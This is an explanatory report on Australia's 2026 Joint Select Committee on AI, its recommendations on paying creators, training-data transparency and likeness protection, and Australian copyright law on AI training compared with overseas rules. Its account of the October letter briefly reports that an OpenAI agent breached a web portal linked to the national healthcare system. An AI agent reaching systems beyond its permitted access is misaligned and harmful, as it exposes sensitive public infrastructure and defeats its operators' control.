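# Australia's parliamentary AI committee on paying creators and protecting likenesses

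## The committee and what it recommended for creators

On 24 November 2026, the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence presented its final report to the Australian Parliament, three months after both houses had set the committee up. It made more than 40 recommendations, ranging from a safety regulator to workplace consultation, and a few concern creators. The committee asked the government to make it easier and fairer for creators to be paid by AI companies that train on their work, and to penalise companies that do not comply. It also called for openness about training data and protection against AI-generated likenesses. The recommendations are not law, and the committee did not say how payment would work.

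Two published accounts cover the recommendations on creators. Bansal's (2026) column for the legal newspaper Lawyers Weekly, *AI is learning from creators' work*, identifies the payment recommendation as number 31 and quotes three words of it. Dynamic Business' news story *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* describes the same recommendation more loosely.

### Copyright, licences and training

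Copyright is the legal right to control the copying of a work such as a novel, a song, a photograph or a news article. In Australia it applies automatically, without registration. The owner is called the rights holder and is often not the creator. For example, a novelist may have assigned the rights to a publisher, and a pop song usually has several rights holders because the composition and the recording have separate copyrights.

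A licence is permission to use a work, normally for a fee and on conditions. Some uses are too small and too numerous for separate deals, such as a café playing songs by many different songwriters. Collecting societies cover these uses by licensing many rights holders' works together and sharing out the fees. The main example in Australian music is APRA AMCOS. It represents songwriters, composers and music publishers in Australia and New Zealand, according to AdNews' *Australian creatives petition Parliament to stop big tech’s copyright violations* (2026).

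An AI model is a very large set of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers by running the model over huge collections of text, images, sound or video and correcting it slightly whenever its output is wrong. To do this, a developer usually has to copy the material. The law firm Ashurst's note *AI and Copyright* explains that training typically uses vast quantities of copyrighted work, and that under Australian law this often requires licences from rights holders. People can't simply open a finished model and list the works used to train it, so a songwriter who suspects that a company used a song has no simple way to check. This is why the debate keeps returning to disclosure as well as payment.

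### How the committee came about

The inquiry was the idea of the conservative Coalition opposition, and the Labor government agreed to it. On 20 August 2026, the day both houses passed the resolutions, Hastie, Duniam and Violi (2026) welcomed the government's support on the Coalition's behalf in *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*. They wanted the committee to examine national security, productivity, competitiveness, living standards, the adequacy of existing laws, and data sovereignty (roughly, a country's control over its own data). They did not mention copyright or creators.

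Copyright was in the terms of reference, the formal list of what a committee must examine. Webb, Newcomb and colleagues (2026) counted 13 areas of inquiry in *From patchwork to playbook*, a briefing from the law firm Clayton Utz. One was the interaction of AI with copyright and other intellectual property law, including the use of Australian creative, cultural and media content in training. They also saw a commercial reason to examine copyright, because they thought AI training in Australia, and the data centre investment that AI companies might bring with it, depended on the copyright question. The committee therefore had two reasons to look at copyright from the start, and these did not obviously lead to the same answer. Bansal finds the same tension in the final report, where the committee wanted both to strengthen copyright and to keep Australia attractive to AI investors.

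Submissions closed on 14 September, less than four weeks after the committee was formed. The final report was due by 30 November, and the committee finished it six days early.

Jo Briskey, a Labor member of the House of Representatives, and Jonno Duniam, a Liberal senator who had signed the August statement, led the committee. Most press accounts call them co-chairs, though Brookes (2026), in *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing*, calls Duniam the deputy chair. The other seats went overwhelmingly to Labor and the Coalition. The campaigning organisation GetUp, in its petition *Stop the Stitch Up* (2026), counted one Independent, Kate Chaney, and described the inquiry as dominated by the two.

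The petition's author went further and thought it very likely that the two major parties had already agreed on the findings. The evidence was that people had 16 working days to write a submission on 14 terms of reference (Clayton Utz counted 13). The short deadline is a fair complaint about people's chance to be heard, but it is weak evidence of a deal, because a parliament that wanted quick advice on a fast-moving technology would have set much the same dates.

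Others objected to how the committee treated its witnesses. After Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared in early October, Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, wrote in The Guardian that it was disappointing that members had not asked Kwon harder questions. When Walsh himself appeared on 21 October, Brookes reports, Duniam demanded to know why he had not sent the committee the tough questions in advance. A week earlier, The Point's *AI Select Committee*, an opinion piece from the Australia Institute, a think tank, had made the criticism in its headline, which offered a choice between "an exercise in scrutiny" and "a corporate sales pitch".

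Independent senator David Pocock was the sharpest critic from inside Parliament and attacked the major parties' "bipartisan approach" in a 69-page dissenting report, according to CPA's *Pocock*, an article in the Communist Party of Australia's newspaper. The petition had listed Chaney as the only Independent on the committee, so Pocock either joined later or took part without being a full member.

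### The October letter

The committee gave its first advice well before the final report. On the night of Monday 12 October it sent the Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, a letter of more than six pages, which it made public the next day. Much of the letter dealt with security. In June an OpenAI agent had breached a web portal linked to the national healthcare system, and the public had learned of it only in September. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reported that the committee wanted independent experts placed inside leading AI companies. It also wanted security agencies to get early access to new models as a condition of letting companies train them in Australia.

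News agencies differed slightly on how strong the committee's copyright advice was. The Australian agency AAP, in The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026), wrote that the committee urged the government to examine and change copyright settings so that Australian creators would be paid for their work and keep control over it. According to Xinhua, the committee recommended a review of those settings and noted that companies were training models overseas on Australian content without compensating its creators. Duniam told reporters that the aim was control over how others use the material "and of course" compensation for it.

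In October the committee wanted creators to have both control and compensation, and it had in mind AI training that takes place abroad. With control, a photographer can refuse to let a company use their pictures, whereas a photographer who is only owed compensation gets paid but has no say in whether the company uses them.

The letter also started a row. Pocock said the Prime Minister's office had checked and annotated a copy before the committee sent it. AAP saw the markups, in which a senior adviser had made several suggestions and written "fine" beside some of the content. Pocock said this amounted to vetting, and that the committee's work was being used for a political purpose instead of providing real scrutiny. Briskey and Duniam insisted that the committee was working independently. Briskey said the committee had reached consensus on the letter, although not every member agreed with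 the overall approach.

AAP saw the document, so an adviser almost certainly read the draft and commented on it. It is unclear whether the comments changed anything, since The Queenslander gave no example of a recommendation that the committee altered or dropped, and nothing connects the notes to the copyright advice in particular. The episode still affects how much weight the recommendations can carry, because a government's agreement with advice it has already seen and marked up is poor evidence that an independent body persuaded it.

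### Recommendation 31, phrase by phrase

According to Bansal, Recommendation 31 calls on the government to make it "easier and fairer" for rights holders and creators to get paid by AI companies training large language models in Australia. It also calls for strong penalties for companies that do not comply. Only "easier and fairer" is a direct quotation, so the exact wording of the rest should not be given too much weight. Even so, nearly every phrase leaves open a question that legislative drafters would have to settle.

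The meaning of "easier" depends on what is hard now. Creators may struggle to find out whether a company used their work, to get it to negotiate, or to take it to court, and each problem needs a different remedy. Dynamic Business describes a mechanism that would make payment easier to *enforce*, which suggests that creators already have a claim and need help pressing it. Bansal's version, easier to be paid, is broader and would also cover a new scheme in which an AI company makes one payment for permission to use everything. That might be the easiest arrangement for both the company and the creators, but it would take away the creators' power to refuse.

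Neither account gives a standard for judging what is "fairer". A payment might be judged against the nothing that many creators receive now, what a willing buyer and seller would agree on, or what the work adds to the model. These standards could produce very different amounts. Fairness among recipients is also a question, since paying the same for every work would please different people than paying by length or readership.

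The recommendation names both rights holders and creators, which seems deliberate because they are often different people. Under copyright law alone, the money goes to the owner. If a novelist has assigned all rights to a publisher, the novelist's share depends on their contract, which may well have been written before anyone considered AI. To pay creators in their own right, the government would have to add a rule about how rights holders share the money, or give creators a separate claim. Dynamic Business also refers to *Australian* creators and rights holders. Copyright treaties require Australia in general to treat foreign authors at least as well as its own, so a mechanism for Australians alone might conflict with them.

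The committee also used the term "large language models", which are the systems behind chatbots and are trained mainly on text. The term clearly covers AI that competes with novelists and journalists. It may not cover AI that competes with composers, photographers and film-makers, since much of it generates music, images or video, and a developer can build such a system without a large language model at its centre. Excluding songwriters would be odd, because they have been among the loudest campaigners. APRA AMCOS led the July 2026 visit to Parliament that AdNews covered, after reports that companies had trained AI on Australian songs without consent, and its open letter drew more than 7,000 signatures. Dynamic Business uses the broader term "AI models". The committee may have used the narrower term loosely, and many chatbots now handle pictures and sound as well, but a statute would need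 to define precisely which systems it covers.

The words "in Australia" have the largest consequences in Recommendation 31. If they describe where the training happens, the recommendation does not cover what the committee complained of in October, which was the use of Australian work to train models overseas. A company could train its model in another country, pay nothing under the scheme, and still sell the model to Australians. Only companies that trained in Australia would pay, even though a government hoping for data centre investment wants them to train there. It is hard to believe that the committee intended the scheme to work this way.

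On another reading, the phrase describes the companies, meaning any that do business in Australia. This would cover far more training, but it would raise the problem of whether an Australian law can attach a duty to copying that took place abroad, perhaps by making payment a condition of selling the model in Australia. A third possibility is that the committee had a future industry in mind. In its October letter, it had already discussed conditions for allowing companies to train in Australia, and payment could be one more. This reading fits the politics best, though it would do nothing for creators whose work has already been used to train existing models. Neither account indicates whether the payments would cover past training. Four days before the committee tabled its report, the firm Shine Lawyers had begun investigating a possible class action. Bansal points out that a payment scheme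 assumes training can go ahead at a price, while the litigants would argue that it should not have happened without consent.

The term "AI companies" is also unclear, because any of three kinds of business might owe the money. A handful of developers train large models from scratch. Many more businesses take a finished model and train it a little further on material they choose, such as a firm that adapts one to a library of textbooks. The same material may also pass through a separate company that only collects and sells data.

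"Strong penalties" would require a duty that companies could breach, which could be to pay a fixed fee, negotiate in good faith, join a scheme or publish a list of sources. Neither account gives an amount or names an enforcer. The committee backed an AI Safety Regulator, which the Prime Minister had foreshadowed on 10 November, but Dynamic Business mentions it separately from copyright and does not describe it as collecting money for creators. Penalties ordinarily go to the state, so a creator whom a company had failed to pay would also need compensation.

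Control, the other half of the October advice, survived as a finding rather than a recommendation. *The certainty AI companies want is called a licence*, a response from the collecting society APRA AMCOS on the day of tabling, welcomed the committee's finding that creators must keep control of their work. A finding records what a committee concluded, while a recommendation calls for government action, and Recommendation 31, as far as Bansal's summary goes, calls for payment. A government could fully implement that recommendation with a scheme that pays everyone and lets nobody refuse, but it could hardly claim to have respected the finding. APRA AMCOS plainly prefers to read the two together, since the "licence" in its title means something that a rights holder can decline to give.

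### Training data and likenesses

Bansal mentions the other recommendations for creators in a single sentence, without their numbers. One calls for transparency about training data. Its purpose is clear enough, because creators cannot seek payment for uses they do not know about, and it is hard to tell from a finished model what went into it. But the term covers a wide range of duties. A company could offer transparency of a kind by publishing a paragraph that said it had used "publicly available text". An author seeking payment would need something more specific, such as a way to search for a title and see when the company had copied it.

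The remaining recommendation concerns AI-generated likenesses. A likeness is the set of features by which people recognise someone, such as face, body and voice, and a realistic computer-made imitation of it is a digital replica. This is a separate problem from payment for training, because an actor could be paid in full under Recommendation 31 and still find a digital replica of themselves advertising a product. Copyright does not protect a face, because a face is not a work. The copyright in a portrait photograph usually belongs to the photographer or a client, so the person in the picture may have no claim under it.

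Bansal describes what the committee wants as "protection", and neither account mentions a new right. Parliament could protect people by making certain replicas an offence or by requiring online platforms to remove them. In either case, a prosecutor or platform would act, rather than the person imitated. A right would let that person sue over a replica or license one for a fee. Licensing may matter a good deal to working actors and singers, because it would let them earn money from their likenesses. Going by the published descriptions, the committee left the legal form of the protection to the government.

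### Legal status and timetable

A committee of this kind can only advise. Recommendation 31 will bind AI companies if the government puts it into a bill and both houses pass it. Until then, companies and creators have the same rights and duties they had on 23 November. By convention, the government replies to a committee's report in writing and says which recommendations it accepts. It does not have to accept any, and it faces few consequences for replying slowly.

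The most recent precedent suggests the government's reply could be slow. An earlier Senate committee on adopting AI delivered its final report in November 2024, and the Australian Government (2026) tabled its response about sixteen months later, on 1 April 2026. At that pace, a reply to the joint committee would arrive around March or April 2028.

Legislation may well come first. Bansal, discussing payment for creators, writes that the government is still consulting and that draft legislation is expected in early 2027. That legislation may not cover copyright, however. In August, before the committee had heard any witnesses, Webb and colleagues reported that a bill was due in Parliament early in 2027, and they linked it to the government's plan for mandatory AI standards. The government may put copyright into the same bill, introduce a second one, or proceed with the standards and leave copyright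 for later.

Work on choosing a payment mechanism was also under way without the committee. On 2 November, three weeks before the final report, the Digital Creators Coalition (2026), an alliance of creative-industry groups, wrote to the Prime Minister. It said the government had released no legislative text but, as the group understood it, was considering several ways of intervening in copyright licensing. These included statutory licensing, in which the law itself gives permission and requires payment; extended collective licensing, in which a collecting society's licence also covers rights holders who never joined, usually unless they opt out; and licensing quotas. The group objected to all of them. Recommendation 31 is broad enough to cover any of these options, as well as leaving the Copyright Act unchanged and simply helping creators to enforce it.

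## How Australian copyright law applies to AI training

Suppose an Australian writer publishes a novel, keeps the copyright, and never gives an AI company permission to use it, but a chatbot can later discuss the plot and imitate the prose passably. Whether anyone has infringed the copyright depends on what the company did with the text at each stage and in which country it did so.

The Copyright Act 1968 has no provision on AI training. Section 31 gives the copyright owner of a novel exclusive rights that include reproducing it in a "material form" and communicating it to the public. Under section 36, a person infringes by doing either of these things in Australia without the owner's licence, or by authorising someone else to do so there. Copying a substantial part of the book is enough (section 14), and courts judge whether a part is substantial more by its quality than by its length. A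 company that honestly believed it could copy the novel has still infringed, although under section 115 it can avoid paying damages if its ignorance was real and reasonable. No Australian court has yet ruled on AI training, so some of the answers below are less certain than others.

### One novel, from download to chatbot

The company has to obtain the text. If it downloads the whole novel from a pirate library, a website that offers books without their owners' permission, the copyright case is straightforward. The download puts a complete copy on the company's computers, and section 10 defines "material form" to include any form of storage, visible or not. The pirate site's earlier infringement is no defence for the company.

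The law is a little less simple for text collected from the open web. Suppose the publisher has put the first chapter on its website as a free sample. It has implicitly allowed readers to load the page, which makes a temporary copy on their devices, and section 43A separately excuses temporary copies that people make in the course of receiving a communication. But a crawler, the program developers use to collect web pages in bulk, keeps the copies it makes. It is hard to argue that offering readers a sample also licensed a company to store it and build a product from it. The first chapter would almost certainly count as a substantial part of the novel. If the company broke a digital lock to reach the text, section 116AN gives the owner a further claim for that alone.

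Anthropic bought large numbers of printed books in the United States and scanned them for training. Under Australian law, someone who buys a book still needs a licence to scan it, because section 21 of the Copyright Act counts converting a work into digital form as reproducing it. Section 43C lets people change a book's format only for private and domestic use.

The developer then cleans the text, joins it to millions of other documents, and splits it into short fragments, each assigned a number, so that computers can process it. Anyone with the key can turn the numbers back into the novel, so the dataset still stores it. Engineers also copy the dataset for backup and to feed many machines at once. Each of these copies is another reproduction. If a separate data supplier compiled the dataset and sold it to the developer, both have copied the novel and infringed its copyright.

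During training, the computers load a stretch of the novel, have the model predict each fragment from the ones before it, and adjust the model's numbers to make the right answer slightly more likely. Section 31 does not list this adjustment among the copyright owner's exclusive rights, which do not cover analysing a work or learning from it. Someone who borrowed the novel from a library and worked out the statistics of its sentences by hand would not infringe copyright. Loading the text creates the legal problem because it puts a copy in the computer's memory, if only for a fraction of a second.

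The developer has a plausible argument for this step, because section 43B excuses a temporary reproduction made incidentally as a necessary part of a technical process of using a copy. However, the exception does not apply to temporary copies made from an infringing copy, so a company that started from a pirated novel can't rely on it. A company that started from a legitimate e-book would have a stronger argument, but section 43B would excuse only the temporary copies in memory, not the lasting copy in the dataset.

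It is harder to say whether the finished model contains the novel. Models can memorise passages, especially those that occur many times in the training data, and sometimes repeat them on request, although they do not store the book as a file that someone could open. If a model holds a substantial part of the novel in this way, anyone who copies the model also copies that part of the novel. The definition in section 10 is wide enough to include stored text that nobody can retrieve. If the model holds only general patterns of language, a person who runs it does not infringe copyright. This question matters little for a company that trained in Australia, because it infringed when it built the dataset, but it may decide the case for a company that did all its copying abroad.

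Output is the last stage. Copyright does not prevent a chatbot from writing a story in the novelist's style, because it protects expression and not ideas or style. If the chatbot prints several pages of the novel word for word, it makes a reproduction, and sending the pages to the user may count as communicating them to the public. An imitation that changes every sentence but keeps the novel's detailed sequence of events and its characters can also infringe. In *Zeccola v Universal City Studios* (1982), the Full Federal Court upheld an injunction against a shark film that had taken its combination of events and characters from *Jaws*.

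It is less clear who would be liable for such output. Under section 22, the person who communicates a work is whoever is responsible for determining the content of the communication. That could be the user, who wrote the request, or the company, which built the system that answered it. The copyright owner could also argue that the company authorised the user's copying, and a court would then consider whether the company could have prevented it and took reasonable steps to do so. In a case before the European Union's highest court, one of the court's advisers suggested in November 2026 that Google could be liable when its Gemini chatbot gives infringing answers, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*.

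### Why fair dealing probably does not cover it

Australia's main defence is fair dealing. The copying must be for one of a few purposes: research or study (section 40), criticism or review (section 41), parody or satire (section 41A), reporting the news (section 42), legal proceedings or professional advice (section 43), or access for people with a disability (section 113E). A court considers whether the dealing was fair only if it was for one of these purposes, so the defence doesn't cover other copying, however useful.

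Research is the only purpose a developer could plausibly claim. Section 40 does not exclude commercial research, as the British equivalent does, and a systematic search for patterns in text is close to the ordinary meaning of the word. But courts look at the purpose of whoever made the copy. In *De Garis v Neville Jeffress Pidler* (1990), a press-clipping company argued that it copied newspaper articles for research. The Federal Court held that the company copied them to sell a service, whatever its clients meant to do with the clippings. A developer that copies novels to build a product for subscribers is in much the same position.

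If a court accepted research as the purpose, the developer would still have to show that the dealing was fair. The considerations in section 40 include how much of the work the person copied, whether they could have bought it at an ordinary price, and the effect on its market or value. The Act automatically treats copying a chapter, or a tenth of a book, for research or study as fair. The developer copied the whole novel, which was on sale at the time. A university team that trained a small model to study Australian dialogue, and never released it, would have a much better chance.

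AI companies' lobbying also suggests that Australian law may not clearly permit training. In July 2026 Anthropic was pushing to be able to train its model legally in Australia (So, 2026, *AI companies’ pitch of creatives-focused fund faces pushback in copyright law impasse*). After similar lobbying in Britain, a House of Lords committee thought companies would not be asking for a new exception if existing law clearly permitted large-scale commercial training (Asokan, 2026, *House Of Lords Committee Endorses Licensing-first Approach To AI And Copyright*). This is weak evidence at best, because a company with a good defence may still prefer a statute to a lawsuit.

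### How American fair use differs

Fair use in the United States is not limited to a fixed list of purposes. A court weighs four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant took, and the effect on the work's market. A use that does something new with the work, which American judges call transformative, is more likely to qualify. An AI developer can therefore argue in California that training is transformative, an argument that an Australian court would not consider.

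American judges have not agreed on whether that argument succeeds. Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, summarised the main rulings in July. In *Bartz v Anthropic*, a federal judge in California held that training a language model on books was fair use, but that building a general library of pirated books was not. In *Kadrey v Meta*, another judge of the same court thought that training would usually not be fair use, largely because a model could flood the market with competing works. Meta still won because the authors' lawyers had not produced evidence of this harm. Under the reasoning in *Bartz*, a company could infringe copyright by keeping a pirated copy of the Australian novel, but not by training on it.

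The third case has since gone to appeal. Ross Intelligence, a legal research startup, had trained a search tool on material derived from Westlaw's headnotes, which are Thomson Reuters' short summaries of points of law. On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld the ruling against Ross, in the first American appellate decision on whether AI training can be fair use. The judges regarded it as an "ordinary copyright case" about a competing product, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*. Authors Alliance, a group that supports broad fair use, criticised the decision. Its *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the headnotes should not have had copyright protection, because there are so few ways to express a point of law.

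The decision is a weaker precedent for novelists than it may sound. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reported that the court stressed Ross was not a generative AI case, although copyright lawyers expected litigants to test the court's reasoning in the pending suits almost at once. Ross built a rival to the product it had copied from, whereas a chatbot rivals a novel only in a looser sense. In February, before the appeal, the law firm Morrison Foerster saw a consensus forming among judges that training a general-purpose model is highly transformative, in *AI Trends for 2026 Copyright Litigation*. The largest pending suit is the New York case against OpenAI. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb, in *The Open Questions in US Generative AI Copyright Litigation* (2026), expected that case to reach the fair use question in August, but OpenAI was still publicising briefs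 from supporters of fair use on 30 October.

### What a text and data mining exception would change

Australian copyright law has no exception for text and data mining, which means using computers to find patterns in large amounts of material and includes training AI models. Such an exception would let people make the copies they need for this without the copyright owners' permission. According to Mallesons' *Why are there no copyright class actions*, a law firm's note from August 2026, the Australian Law Reform Commission pointed out the gap in 2013 and recommended a fair use exception that would have filled it. The government of the day did not act on the recommendation, and the present government has ruled out a text and data mining exception.

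Other countries' exceptions vary. Japan allows copying for purposes other than enjoying the work, and Singapore allows computational analysis even for commercial purposes. Asokan notes that copyright owners cannot opt out of either exception. Singapore also prevents them from overriding its exception by contract. The European Union's general exception also covers commercial text and data mining, but it does not apply if the owner has reserved the right.

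Under Singapore's rule, a company in Sydney that had lawful access to the novel as an e-book could store it in a dataset and train on it without infringing. The novelist would lose the power to refuse and most of the power to charge, since few companies pay for permission they don't need. Under the European rule, the novelist would keep both powers, but only by reserving the right in a form that a crawler could read. Singapore and the European Union both require lawful access to the work, so using copies from a pirate library could still infringe. An exception for analysis might not cover memorised text either, and a German court has already held that it didn't in a case about song lyrics.

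### Sydney and Texas

Copyright is territorial, so each country's law governs what people do there. In the simplest case, a company downloads the novel to servers in Sydney, builds its dataset there and trains its model there. Section 36 applies to every copy, and fair dealing probably excuses none of them. The owner could seek damages and an injunction, even if the company had its headquarters in San Francisco or sold the model only in Europe. A company that compiled its dataset in Sydney but trained the model overseas would still have infringed by compiling the dataset.

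There may be few such cases. Mallesons finds little evidence that companies do substantial AI training in Australia.

If the company instead downloads the same novel in Texas, trains there, and sells the model to Australians, it has not infringed under section 36, because none of the copying happened in Australia. American law governs the copying, and the novelist can sue in an American court. The outcome would depend on fair use, and neither the Californian rulings nor the Third Circuit's would bind a federal court in Texas, which is bound by Fifth Circuit precedent.

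The *Bartz* settlement gives an idea of what an Australian author might get from American law. Anthropic agreed to pay US$1.5 billion, roughly US$3,000 for each of 482,460 books, and the court gave final approval in July 2026. As Mallesons explains, the settlement covered only books that Anthropic had downloaded from two pirate collections and that had been registered with the US Copyright Office. Australia has no copyright register, and an Australian publisher with no American edition has little reason to register a book in the US. An unregistered book would have been left out, although its owner kept the right to sue separately.

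The novelist's other option is to sue over the sale in Australia. Section 37 of the Copyright Act covers importing an article for sale, and section 38 covers selling it. An importer infringes under section 37 if they knew, or ought to have known, that making the article themselves in Australia would have infringed copyright. Parliament wrote these provisions with goods such as pirated books in mind, so the novelist would have to persuade a court that they also apply to an AI model.

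### The Getty case

The closest guide is an English case. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in 2023 for training an image generator called Stable Diffusion on millions of its pictures. Getty dropped its claims about the training itself at the end of the trial because there was no evidence that any of the training had happened in the United Kingdom. It still argued that importing the model was an infringement, because making the model in the United Kingdom would have infringed its copyright (Adde 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*).

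In November 2025 Justice Joanna Smith rejected the claim. Sections 22 and 23 of the British Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 apply to an article that is an "infringing copy". She accepted that software could be an article, but ruled that a model that has never held copies of the works is not an infringing copy (quoted in Engadget's *UK High Court sides with Stability AI over Getty in copyright case*). On that view, copying works during training does not by itself make the finished model an infringing copy.

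Getty obtained permission to appeal the following month. Tobitt (2025) reports in Press Gazette that Getty argued an article can be an infringing copy without containing an actual copy, and that the judge said the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models". The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. Asokan explains that the judges will interpret the phrase "infringing copy" but will not examine whether Stable Diffusion stores any pictures, because Getty never claimed that it did.

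Memorisation could therefore still matter in a case about a novel. A week after the English judgment, the Munich Regional Court ruled on a claim by GEMA, the German music collecting society, over song lyrics in ChatGPT. It found that two of OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics and therefore contained copies of them. OpenAI is appealing. Like a novelist's case, the Munich case concerned text, and Asokan suggests that differences between image and language models may partly explain the two results. But lyrics are short and appear on many websites. A novel that sold 4,000 copies may appear in the training data only once or twice, so its copyright owner would find it much harder to show that the model had memorised a substantial part of it.

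English rulings do not bind Australian courts. The Australia Act 1986 ended the last appeals to London, and in *Cook v Cook* the same year the High Court of Australia held that English precedents are useful only to the extent that their reasoning is persuasive. Australian judges still read them closely when the two countries' statutes are similar.

The Australian and UK statutes differ on the point that Getty lost. The test in section 37 is whether *making* the article would have infringed in Australia, and the section does not use the phrase "infringing copy". A novelist could argue that making the model involved copying the whole novel, which would have infringed in Australia, and that it doesn't matter whether the model still contains any of it. The company would reply that copying something while making an article is different from making an infringing article. A historian who illegally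 photocopies a novel while writing a study of it has infringed by photocopying, but few people would say that the historian's own book infringes. The company could add that section 10 extends the word "article" to electronic reproductions and copies, and that a model containing none of the novel is neither. The novelist's argument looks somewhat stronger than Getty's did in England, though it would take a bold judge to accept it.

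The company could also avoid the dispute by keeping the model on a server in Texas. Customers of the big chatbots mostly do not receive the model; they send it questions over the internet and get answers back. If no article enters Australia, section 37 does not apply, even if Getty wins on appeal. The novelist would then have a claim under Australian law only over answers that reproduced a substantial part of the book.

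### Training "in Australia"

If "in Australia", in Bansal's summary of Recommendation 31, describes where the training takes place, the recommendation covers the Sydney case, where the novelist already has a good claim, but not the Texas case, where the claim is weak. It would still help in Sydney, because a right to sue a large company is of little use to a writer who can't afford to sue. But on the available evidence, it would apply to very little of the training that produced today's models.

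A payment scheme limited to training in Australia might suit AI companies better than the present law. Today a company that wants to train there needs permission from every copyright owner, and any of them can refuse. If Parliament replaced those permissions with a payment, the company could train lawfully at a known cost. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Australia AI copyright fight* that in July AI companies were offering data centre investment in return for a copyright exemption for training in Australia. The scheme would give them much of what they wanted, though not for free. The payment would have to be low, because a company that disliked the price could keep training overseas.

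To cover the Texas case, Australia would need a rule about selling or supplying the model in the country. The House of Lords committee identified the same gap and suggested requiring developers to disclose their training data as a condition of market access, as well as using the government's purchasing power. Asokan describes these ideas as largely untested. Australia's Parliament could also amend section 37 to cover models trained abroad on unlicensed work, which would settle the argument about the word "article" but would not address models that never enter the country.

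### The Shine Lawyers investigation

Some creators may go to court before Parliament acts, though nobody has sued yet. On 20 November 2026, Shine Lawyers opened its investigation into what Bansal says was reported as Australia's first potential AI copyright class action. The Queenslander's *Artists eye class action over AI copyright ‘theft’* (2026) names OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google's parent company Alphabet, and Anthropic among the developers under investigation. The firm is examining whether they copied music, lyrics, sound recordings and visual art without consent, and whether authors also have a claim. Craig Allsopp, its head of class actions, called the possible use of artists' work without permission or payment "deeply troubling" and invited creators to come forward.

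A class action lets one claimant sue on behalf of many. In the Federal Court it needs at least seven people whose claims arise from similar circumstances and share a substantial question. Three months before Shine's announcement, Mallesons wrote that nobody had ever brought a class action over copyright in Australia because most of what a copyright owner has to prove is specific to that owner.

The novelist would have to prove ownership, which could mean tracing the rights through a publishing contract and perhaps later assignments. They would also have to show that the company copied this particular book, which is difficult without access to the training data, and that it took a substantial part. If the claim is about the dataset, a substantial part is easy to show because the company copied the whole book. If the claim is about output, two novelists in the same dataset may have quite different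 cases, because the chatbot may repeat one novelist's work word for word and never the other's. Unless the court accepts the argument about importation, the novelist must also show that the copying happened in Australia, which is probably the greatest obstacle. The Queenslander mentions an investigation by The Atlantic that found songs by Kylie Minogue and Jimmy Barnes in AI training databases, but those databases were overseas.

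Claimants must also prove what they lost. An American owner can choose statutory damages of US$750 to US$30,000 for each work, or up to US$150,000 for wilful infringement, without proving any loss. Australia has no equivalent. Under section 115 the owner can claim compensation or the infringer's profits, but must prove the amount. A court can add damages for flagrant infringement, and copying from a known pirate library would be an obvious candidate. Where there is no provable loss, Mallesons describes a fallback called negotiating damages, the fee that a willing owner and a willing company would have agreed on. But a bestselling novelist's fee would be far higher than an obscure blogger's, so the court might have to work out thousands of separate fees. Litigation funders, who pay for class actions in return for a share of the proceeds, tend to want a figure for the total damages before they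 commit. The defendants could also ask the court under section 33N of the Federal Court of Australia Act to break up the class because the claims have too little in common.

Under section 134 of the Copyright Act, owners have six years from an infringement to sue. Copying from 2020 is already reaching that limit. An investigation does not stop the six-year period from running, but filing a class action would.

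Bansal contrasts a lawsuit over missing consent with a payment scheme that presumes use. The contrast is weaker when the court assesses damages, because negotiating damages are also a price for use. But the court sets that price by imagining a negotiation in which the novelist could have refused. If Parliament fixed a fee of, say, $20 a book for future training, the companies would certainly argue that $20 was a reasonable fee for past training as well.

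A scheme that covered only future training could run alongside the litigation, with damages for past copying and fees for new copying. A scheme that also covered past training would have to deal with owners' existing claims. Parliament could not simply cancel those claims, because a right to sue can count as property and the Constitution requires just terms when the Commonwealth acquires property. Some claimants want the companies to stop copying. Under either scheme, if owners could not withhold permission, these claimants could win in court over the old copies and still have to let the same company make new ones.

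## Why the government is reconsidering its copyright rules

In October 2025 the Australian government refused to let AI companies train on copyrighted work without permission or payment. By September 2026 it was consulting on two schemes that would let them train by default once they had made paid deals with part of the creative industry. Ministers say they still want creators to control their work. Many creators' organisations think the government has reversed its position, and they blame the AI companies' offers to build data centres.

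### The refusal of October 2025

The Senate committee on adopting AI published its final report on 26 November 2024, and three of its 13 recommendations concerned creators. The committee wanted the government to keep consulting creators about the "unprecedented theft of their work" by multinational technology companies (Parliament of Australia, *Final report*, 2024). It also wanted developers to disclose the copyrighted works they trained on, and to license and pay for them. It asked for urgent consultation on how to pay creators when companies sell AI outputs based on their work. The Copyright Agency (2024), a collecting society for authors, publishers and visual artists, welcomed the recommendations.

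The Senate committee therefore thought the problem was the companies' conduct, not the Copyright Act. Some witnesses disagreed. A group that handles copyright for schools and technical colleges argued that Australia's lack of an American-style fair use exception put "significant impediments" in the way of AI development. The Copyright Agency's *Government response to Senate Adopting AI inquiry* (2026) says the agency replied that developers could already use a vast range of content lawfully, including under licence. AAP reported that Coalition senators feared extra rules would hold back business productivity.

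The Productivity Commission, the government's main economic advisory body, took up the question next, also out of concern for productivity. Its interim report in the third quarter of 2025 raised the option of a copyright exception for text and data mining. Creators objected at once. Dean Ormston, the head of APRA AMCOS, told a Senate inquiry that technology companies "don't need an exemption. They need a licence", according to CISAC's *Tech giants delaying AI innovation, says music industry*.

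On 26 October 2025 the Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, ruled the exception out, saying this would give creators certainty. She said the government had "no plans to weaken copyright protections when it comes to AI", and she told the technology and creative industries to find "sensible and workable solutions" together, Mediaweek reported. The presenter in the Attorney-General's Department's *ABC Radio Interview* took the decision to mean that big technology companies should pay for the work they train on. The Productivity Commission then retreated as well, advising the government in its final report to monitor the issue for three years and to act only if the uncertainty about training remained.

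### What the refusal left open

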